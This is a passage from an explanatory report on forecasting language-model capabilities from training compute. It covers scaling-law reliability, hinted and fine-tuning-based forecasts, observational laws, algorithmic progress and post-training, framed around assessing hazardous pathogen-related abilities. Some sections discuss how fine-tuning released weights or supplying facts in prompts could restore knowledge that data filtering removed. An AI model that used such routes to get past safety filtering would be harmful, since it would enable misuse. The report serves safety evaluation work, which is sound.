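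4. Accuracy. The score is 1 if the correct answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

A made-up question with four choices shows where the trouble arises.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities of the wrong answers | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −3.22 | −1.61 |
| Share among the listed choices | 0.40 | 0.40 |
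| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is five times as likely as the smaller one to write the correct answer, so its loss on the question is much lower. But the probability of one wrong answer has risen even more. The correct answer's share of the total probability across the answer choices is the same for both models, and the larger model gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute within five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters, using twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting log-likelihood to probability did not change the rank correlations, because it leaves the models in the same order. Restricting the probability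 to the listed choices cut the share to about 40%, and converting to accuracy reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

The wrong answers cause the drop. The first two quantities depend only on the correct answer, whose probability grows fairly steadily with compute. The share and the accuracy also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer. That probability tends to grow with compute too, perhaps because a better model recognises which wrong answers are plausible. But the relationship is very loose. Among cases where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude.

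The Brier score was little help in forecasting, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. This qualifies the 2023 argument, in which switching to the Brier score made jumps in LaMDA's results disappear, since a measure can change smoothly and still be hard to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to beating the correct answer, so the shifts do not simply cancel out. This is a good reason to distrust averages, but the researchers measured individual questions, and averages have sometimes been easier to predict.

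### How often scores follow a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often a benchmark score follows a simple function of the loss. They used results from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024). Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the 46 tasks (39%).

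Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five kinds of behaviour:

- Inverse scaling: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic scaling: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy scaling: the score improves, but with too much scatter for a good fit.
- Trendless scaling: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough scaling: the score stays flat and then rises steeply.

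Inverse and nonmonotonic scaling are particularly difficult for forecasters because an extrapolation can get even the direction of change wrong. Random variation between training runs can produce these patterns. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as models grew over some ranges of model size, because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

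Researchers can use what Caballero and colleagues call a broken neural scaling law to describe curves that bend. The formula joins several power laws, with a smooth transition at each break. It can fit a breakthrough well once there are measurements on both sides of it. But as Lourie and colleagues point out, the part of the curve before a break doesn't determine the part after it, so researchers cannot predict the later part from small models.

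The relation between loss and score also depends on which text researchers use to measure loss. Models trained on different data have to be compared on a common text, and there is no obvious choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code, even though each model's CoQA score was the same in both comparisons.

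Results did not always carry over between research teams either. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's team and a second team had used, and the trends differed on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores changed direction while the other's followed a clean curve. The teams had formatted the task differently, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second team's scores seemed to have no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

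The 39% calls for caution because, as with BoolQ, some of the 28 failures may reflect the experiment more than the task. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two existing projects they relied on may share biases they missed, and that their conclusion applies to current practice, which better measurement and fitting could improve. The 46 tasks were also not a random sample of abilities, so the figure does not mean that a new virology test has a 39% chance of being predictable. It is still enough to show that a developer cannot assume predictability without checking.

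### Where forecasts have worked

Lourie and colleagues got their discouraging count from the same data in which Gadre and colleagues had found a regular relation between the loss and the error averaged over many tasks. Both results can be true, because irregular movements on separate tasks partly offset each other and make the average smoother than most of its components. Such an average helps a developer choose between training mixtures, but it is little help to someone worried about a single dangerous ability, which could change a lot without much effect on the average.

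Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained good forecasts for individual benchmarks. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted a formula directly from compute C to accuracy Q:

−ln Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing counted as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, where Q is the score, the score rises from 3% to about 17%, 42%, 65% and 80%. The exact-match calculation has the same form. There, −ln Q is 20 times the loss on the answer, so if that loss follows a power law, −ln Q does too.

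Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on mathematical word problems. A broken scaling law with one break did slightly worse on average, at 2.5 points, though each formula was closer on six of the twelve. They also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting the loss first and converting it to accuracy, because the second method compounds the errors of two fits.

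These results come from favourable conditions. For the main extrapolation test, the team kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20 and fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The forecast was therefore about how fast an ability would improve once it had appeared.

OpenAI had attempted a longer extrapolation for GPT-4, predicting average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, and noted that performance on individual problems can get worse with scale even when the average improves smoothly. The average also can't include problems that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

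OpenAI also gave a counterexample. Hindsight Neglect is a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a poor result.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the researchers trying to predict different things. Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores on whole benchmarks, using models that already scored above chance, a fixed training recipe, and a range of less than one order of magnitude of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single questions, where a shift between two wrong answers can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different data and included tasks on which small models may have had no measurable ability. The conditions Krajewski and colleagues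 chose suit forecasting, and the other findings don't contradict their results.

The developer in the pathogen example would have to recreate those conditions. It could train a ladder of models with one recipe, give each of them the virology test, and fit a curve to the total score. Its 5 × 10^25 FLOP model would use more than a thousand times the compute of Krajewski's largest run, so the developer would need trial models much larger than Krajewski's to keep the extrapolation short. Those models would also have to score clearly above chance. If they all do no better than guessing, their scores form a flat line, which is equally consistent with the full-size model failing the test and with it passing.

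## Predicting abilities that small models do not yet show

Suppose the developer in the pathogen example trains its ladder of models and every one of them scores zero on the virology test. The models still differ in ways the score doesn't reveal, and a forecast has to rely on one of those differences. Researchers have tried giving small models part of the solution, training them on the task, and measuring how closely their predictions follow a correct answer. They have also used the scores of larger models that other developers have published. (Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead, for structures that form before an ability does.)

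### Giving the models part of the solution

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, a team at Stanford University turned each benchmark into a series of easier versions by giving the models a controlled amount of help. The hint level H measures the help, and at H = 0 the test is the original one. The team used three kinds of hint:

- Truncation: the model reads the first part of a correct solution, and H is the fraction it sees.
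- Masking: the model reads the whole solution with words blanked out at random, and H is the fraction left visible.
- Logit mixing: a stronger "teacher" model influences every token of the answer. Both models give each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's own.

The team removed the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking so that a model couldn't copy it. Forecasting then takes three steps.

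1. Test every small model at many hint levels.
2. Fit a single formula to all the scores: accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β1 C + β2 H + β3)).
3. Set H to zero and C to the value for the large model, and calculate its accuracy on the original test.

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the highest accuracy the fitted curve can reach, and F and B set its lower limit. All the constants come from the fit.

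An example with made-up constants shows why this can work. Let F and B be 0, A be 1, and the sum inside σ be 2C + 8H − 46. Two small models then have these scores:

| Compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 10^20 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |

On a test of 100 questions, both models would probably score zero without a hint, but their scores clearly differ at the higher hint levels. A tenfold increase in compute raises the score exactly as much as showing the model another quarter of the solution. The larger model scores 50% when shown three quarters of the solution (H = 0.75), so a model with three further tenfold increases in compute, at 10^23 FLOP, should score 50% without a hint.

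The forecast depends on this exchange rate between compute and hints staying the same down to H = 0, where it can't be confirmed from the small models' scores. The Stanford team plotted the combinations of compute and hint level that gave equal scores, and the lines were roughly straight and parallel, as the formula requires. The fit was worse near the bottom of the range.

The most demanding test used the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solve at most about 2% of the problems, and the 10^23 FLOP model solves 25.9%. With logit mixing and only the models of up to 10^20 FLOP, the team forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, an error half the size of the true score. Including models of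 up to 10^22 FLOP in the fit reduced the error only to 12 points.

That accuracy required training several models at each size with different random seeds and averaging their scores. Across nine forecasts from ladders of different lengths, the mean error was 3.3 points with the extra runs and 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. A developer who trains one model per size, as most do, should expect an error closer to 10.2 points.

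The team also tested published families of post-trained models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, on a mathematics competition (AIME) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. For these tests, they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across these families and Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21 exaggerates the improvement, because a curve fitted to scores of zero can produce almost any forecast. In one case the ordinary fit predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. Nobody would have relied on that forecast, so the 4.3-point error is a better measure of the method than the reduction from 21.

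The team's main results exclude any model family in which even the largest model scored zero, because the team considered those forecasts "trivial". They aren't trivial for a safety team, which doesn't know in advance whether the next model will score zero. The published forecast errors therefore give little idea of how often hinting would raise a false alarm.

Some kinds of help are useless for forecasting. If the testers supplied the right answer to half the questions, every model that scores zero unaided would score 50%, and the helped scores could not be used to tell them apart. The team proves that forecasts based on this kind of help can never be better than forecasts based on the unhinted scores. A hint is useful only if models closer to the ability can exploit it better. Very weak models may be unable to exploit any written hint. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP got at most 12% under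 truncation even when they saw the whole solution except the answer, so the team used logit mixing for the longest forecasts.

### Training small models on the task

A model that fails a task when prompted may succeed after some training on it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on more examples of a task let weaker models perform above chance. They extrapolated this pattern to zero examples to predict how strong a model must be to perform above chance without fine-tuning.

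1. Take checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pre-training, all of them from before the ability appears.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of data from the task, and test it.
3. Fit the formula: score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which the score starts to rise.
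4. Describe the movement of that threshold by E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c, and extrapolate D down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The output is a threshold loss for the untrained task, with a range of uncertainty, rather than a score. Converting that loss to compute requires a separate fit from compute to loss, which adds its own errors.

Snell and colleagues predicted thresholds from checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. It succeeded with models that used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the difference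 was only about twofold.

Any prediction within 0.1 nats counted as a success, which is generous. Under the Chinchilla formula, quadrupling the compute at this scale lowers the loss by only 0.07 to 0.08 nats, so a prediction could be off by the effect of the method's full fourfold range and still pass. This comparison is only rough, and many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1 nats. Even so, a fourfold increase in compute is less than one step between generations of frontier models, but hinting has since been used to forecast GSM8K performance from a thousand times less compute.

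Snell and colleagues also tried a harder task, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. All three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero on it. After fine-tuning the models on varying amounts of data, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The prediction applies to larger models trained on the same data, which Meta hasn't released, so nobody can check it.

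It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that pre-training would eventually produce, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. The difference is important for misuse. Snell and colleagues often needed only a few hundred examples to raise a weak model above chance. If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can do the same, and they would get the ability earlier than the forecast for the model without fine-tuning suggests.

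### Measuring progress on the answer itself

The loss on the correct answers can fall while the score is still flat, so two-stage scaling laws predict that loss first and then convert it to a score.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each model's loss on the correct answers, and then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy:

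accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0))) + b

With k negative, accuracy rises as the loss L falls. They used the two fits to forecast the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger took about 200 times the compute of the biggest model on the ladder, and the whole ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two targets together. Forecasts were within 2 points on four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and the average error across all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy in a single step from model size and data gave average errors above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues found the single step better, perhaps because their test conditions were more favourable.

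When the loss on the answers fluctuated a lot between the last few checkpoints of the largest of the small ladder models, the forecast of the big model's accuracy tended to be worse. A developer can measure this fluctuation before starting the large run, so it gives some warning of a bad forecast.

Bhagia and colleagues also avoided part of the problem by their choice of test format. Usually, a model reads the options and replies with a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. The researchers instead calculated the loss on each option separately and counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice, which gives useful scores at much smaller sizes. They list chance-level scores among the small models used for prediction as a likely cause of failed predictions.

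The Stanford team fitted a two-stage law to the small Delphi models' loss on worked GSM8K solutions alone, and the forecasts for the largest model were wrong by roughly 16 to 24 points. The small models' loss was improving, but their scores were near zero, so the team could not determine from them what loss a model needs to succeed. The Delphi developers had solved this by adding eleven published models that could already do the task, which fixed the position of the second curve. A developer at the frontier has no such models to add, because by assumption nobody has published a better one.

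Other measurements may follow the score more closely than loss does. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had each model read expert-written solutions and recorded its predictions at every token. They calculated ten statistics, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely, and averaged each in eight ways that give more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones. This gives 80 proxy metrics from a single reading, without the model having to solve the problem.

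Patel and colleagues tested the metrics as forecasts by using early checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its final accuracy after about 18 times as much training. For each task, they chose the proxy metric that had extrapolated best within the early checkpoints. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy was the best of the three on only five benchmarks, so its advantage comes largely from avoiding very large errors. The benchmarks were also fairly easy multiple-choice tasks. For hard reasoning problems, they extrapolated the proxy metrics but did not forecast accuracy.

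Ranking models was more successful. A combination of metrics learned from other benchmarks was used to rank 18 models on held-out hard reasoning tests. The ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for general loss. A safety team could use such a ranking to decide which of several models to run an expensive test on first, but it doesn't predict when or at what scale an ability will appear.

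### Learning from published models

A company that can't afford to train its own series of models of increasing size can use public models instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed this method in 2024 and called it observational scaling laws. Public models differ in their training recipes, so their scores don't track compute closely, but models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The method uses these correlations to place each model on a scale of general capability, then relates that position to the model's score on the task of interest.

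A general scale of capability may miss a specialised ability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in their models' scores, and only the largest clearly rose with compute. Compute was therefore a much better guide to a model's overall strength than to what it was unusually good at.

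Their main subject was the upper edge of the scores. Thousands of published models start from a smaller number of pre-trained ones, and post-training makes some of them far better than others with the same pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a capability boundary, a curve that 98% of models at a given compute should fall on or below. It has the form

boundary = y0 + h × σ(a + b × log10 of compute)

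and they fitted it with a penalty 49 times heavier for each point by which a model exceeds the curve than for each point by which it falls short, which pushes the curve up to the 98% level. For 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 54% on hard competition mathematics and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

To see whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each period and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models on or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Because the curve is supposed to leave only 2% of models above it, an error of two points can mean twice as many exceptions as planned. Across all six benchmarks, the curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. They checked only the range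 of compute that both periods shared, so their results show that the boundary for a given amount of compute stays fairly stable for a few months, but not whether it extends to larger models.

The boundary moved on mathematics. In a related model that uses parameter count instead of compute, the 98% level for a language model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may reflect longer training, since later models of the same size have often been trained on far more text. But a regulator who had used the early curve to dismiss models of this size as too weak at mathematics to need attention would have been badly wrong.

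The team later tested another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best scores on most tasks, again with mathematics as the main exception. These boundaries are well suited to a screening claim because they estimate what a skilled developer could get out of a given amount of compute. However, they allow for exceptions by design, which makes them unsuited to an inability claim. Zhang and colleagues avoided using the highest score at each level of compute because outliers are so common, but when an ability is dangerous, the outliers are the ones that matter for safety.

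### Using the methods on a hazardous task

None of these studies tested its method on a dangerous capability. *Hinted Scaling Laws* leaves safety evaluations to future work, and the nearest case is probably the unchecked APPS forecast. A developer applying the methods to pathogen-related capabilities would lack some of the inputs the methods need, and others would be dangerous to produce.

Hints and proxy metrics both need correct solutions. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Stanford team had a frontier model write the solutions and used only 176 of the 2,500 questions, partly because each needed a correct solution. If no model can do the task, human experts have to write the solutions. The safeguards are supposed to keep people from getting a complete, verified procedure for making a pathogen, so the developer would probably substitute harmless laboratory problems, and the forecast would then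 apply only to those.

Logit mixing also needs a teacher. For Delphi, this could be a stronger Llama model that happened to split text into the same tokens. For the published model families, the teacher had to come from the same family and be shown the solutions, and the forecasts were poor. Fine-tuning needs no teacher, but the developer would have to collect examples of harmful assistance, train models on them, and keep those models from leaking.

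Long tasks, such as cyberattacks and laboratory projects, are harder still because they combine many skills. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may work less well on them, and Patel and colleagues didn't test such tasks. Hinting might extend to them more easily, though this is so far only a proposal. Testers could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model continue. Hinting could also save money by reducing the number of attempts needed. On ordinary benchmarks, one hinted attempt per problem ranked weak models about as well as five unhinted ones, and a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model.

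An observational law requires many models' scores on the same test of hazardous abilities. Zhang and colleagues could recover nearly the same boundaries with about a fifth of the testing budget, so the budget may not be the main obstacle. The organisation holding the test would need access to other developers' models, or would have to share questions it has reasons to keep secret. Even with those scores, the law couldn't be used to predict an ability that no published model has.

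The pathogen developer's best option is probably hinting, with worked solutions to questions its experts consider safe to handle. To stay within the thousandfold range tested on Delphi, its ladder would have to reach 5 × 10^22 FLOP, with several runs at each size. Suppose the developer forecasts that the full model will score zero, with an error of about 4 points, close to the median in the Stanford experiments. Any safety margin would have to allow for a model that succeeds on 4% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a user who made 50 would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

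## What a training-compute figure leaves out

A scaling relation holds for one training recipe, and developers keep changing their recipes. Two models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can have very different abilities because one developer used better algorithms, better data or more post-training. Users can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer or make more attempts. Researchers have tried to measure each of these effects separately, and some of their estimates are extremely uncertain.

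### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer two years later needs 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the developer needs only 2.8 × 10^24. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at two to six times a year, so both rates are plausible.

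To compare models from different years, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficient the training recipe is relative to a reference recipe. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP by a recipe ten times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. According to the same report, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Effective compute would then grow 10- to 30-fold a year, depending on how much efficiency improves each year.

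Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain in three steps.

1. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score about 50%.
2. Within families of models that share a recipe, they fitted capability = k × ln(compute) + b. Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe.
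3. They kept k fixed and measured how fast b rose among the best models. A rise of Δb is worth a factor of e^(Δb/k) in compute.

With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the gain is e^1.77, or about sixfold. But k was estimated from only three model families, all Meta's Llama models, and a small change in k changes the gain a lot. The Llama 2 value of k (0.20) gives a fourfold gain, and the Llama 3.1 value (0.12) gives a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

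Other methods give different estimates of algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Counting only open models and removing the fall in hardware prices leaves a threefold annual gain, but this is a gain in the cost of using models and only indirect evidence about training. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate 2.1 times a year from training experiments. A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It tracks the smallest amount of training compute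 with which any model has reached each level of capability.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from February 2026, surveys published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their error bars range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and includes gains from post-training and better data as well as algorithms. The table applies the central estimates to a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP.

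| Source | Gain per year | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 1,400. Part of the spread comes from measuring different things, since a rate that holds the data fixed should be lower than one that counts every improvement. Some of the rest comes from thin evidence, because methods that draw a trend line through the models that used the least compute at each capability level often have only a handful of points. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models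 implies an absurd improvement of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose loss above the floor is proportional to 1/C^0.08 under an old recipe and 1/C^0.10 under a new one, where C is training compute, and the two recipes give equal loss at 10^15 FLOP. Matching a model trained by the new recipe with 10^19 FLOP then takes 10^20 FLOP under the old recipe, and matching one trained with 10^23 takes 10^25. The new recipe is ten times as efficient in the first case and a hundred times as efficient in the second, although the recipe itself has not changed.

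Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTMs that came before them, and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Most later changes to the transformer gave small gains that did not grow with scale. The gains also overlapped: multiplying the individual gains from the changes they tested predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but together the changes gave only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the efficiency gains claimed in separate papers is therefore likely to overstate the total.

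Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives an estimated total improvement of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from developers applying a few good ideas at ever larger scales.

How fast progress appears to be depends on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. A fast rate measured against an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP with today's recipe will need less compute in two years.

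These results come from very small models, with fewer than 30 million parameters. The extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, while outsiders have been able to check loss forecasts for a fixed recipe over only about two. The difference between architectures is probably real, but the figure of 3,360 could be badly wrong.

### Better data and filtered data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) measured the contributions of data and model design separately. The team took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses measured on different texts are not comparable. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and better model recipes the same effect as 3.7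 times. Using the newest of both was equivalent to about 15 times the compute over six years, or 1.57 times a year, well below the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

Data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Many improvements in model design also save no compute at small scale but make large training runs possible.

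The Pile, a collection that includes biomedical papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than an older and much smaller collection of web pages. This odd result is more relevant to safety than the averages. The team's explanation is that the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and biomedical papers help little with those. The order could easily reverse on a virology test. A developer who converts the Pile's result into effective compute would conclude that it is an inefficient source of training data, and would overlook the hazardous knowledge a model might learn from it.

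Developers can also remove hazardous knowledge deliberately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this by filtering text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, out of the training data. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models had little of the hazardous knowledge that the team's proxy tests measured, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. If a developer replaces every hazardous document with a harmless one of the same length, N and D stay the same, so the 6ND formula gives the same compute figure. The average loss would barely change either, because so little ordinary text depends on that knowledge.

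The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards could withstand. This is good evidence that filtering is harder to undo than a trained refusal. But fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, so an attacker with much more data and compute might still succeed.

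The team also found a more basic limit to filtering, which is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best when the dangerous information is hard to find. It is also easier to apply to pathogens than to cyberattacks, which draw heavily on ordinary programming knowledge that developers want their models to have.

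A third use of data makes training compute misleading in the opposite direction. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier model from Google, with 3% of the compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Distillation alone doesn't extend the frontier, since somebody has to train the larger model first, but it can bring an existing capability to developers with far smaller budgets.

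### Post-training and GPT-5

OpenAI's recent models are the best-known case of capability rising while training compute fell. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. The exact amounts are not public.

GPT-5 was nonetheless much more capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The 0.56 difference is about what the best models gain in a year. With their average value for k, a developer who kept to one training recipe would have needed about 28 times as much compute to gain that much. This estimate is very rough, and some of the difference in scores comes from the longer reasoning that the high setting allows. Even so, the comparison shows that a ranking by training compute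 can be badly wrong about which models are more capable.

The comparison does not show that pre-training has stopped working. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models to a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. On this account, developers turned to post-training because it gave them more improvement for their money. GPT-4.5 still disappointed many people, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how its reception added to doubts about scaling within AI companies.

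Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports a chip count for GPT-6 Astra, but compute also depends on how fast the chips ran and for how long. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a month of training would come to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and six months to 1.6 × 10^27.

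Post-training improves some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared models that had only been pre-trained with the best post-trained models at the same pre-training compute. The two groups scored close together on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but the pre-trained models were far behind on hard mathematics and instruction following. A developer who tests a model before post-training could therefore underestimate its reasoning much more than its knowledge.

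Some of the gains come from training models for the kind of task on the test. Developers have legitimate reasons to do this, and it is different from training on leaked test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt corrected for it by fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing. This removed much of the advantage that newer models had over older ones at equal compute. Some apparent cases of emergence also faded, because smaller models scored above chance after training on the task format.

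This result suggests that part of the measured progress in efficiency comes from training models for familiar tests. Most of it probably doesn't, since newer models also do better on tasks nobody prepared them for. Developers presumably do not train their models to pass tests of weapon-making, so efficiency gains measured on mathematics may overstate the gains in that area. This is less of a concern for cyberattacks, because developers train models intensively on programming.

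### How far reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning further complicates a training-compute figure, because a FLOP of it doesn't yield the same improvement as a FLOP of pre-training. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. The second trend is roughly twice as steep, so ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as tripling the compute used to answer.

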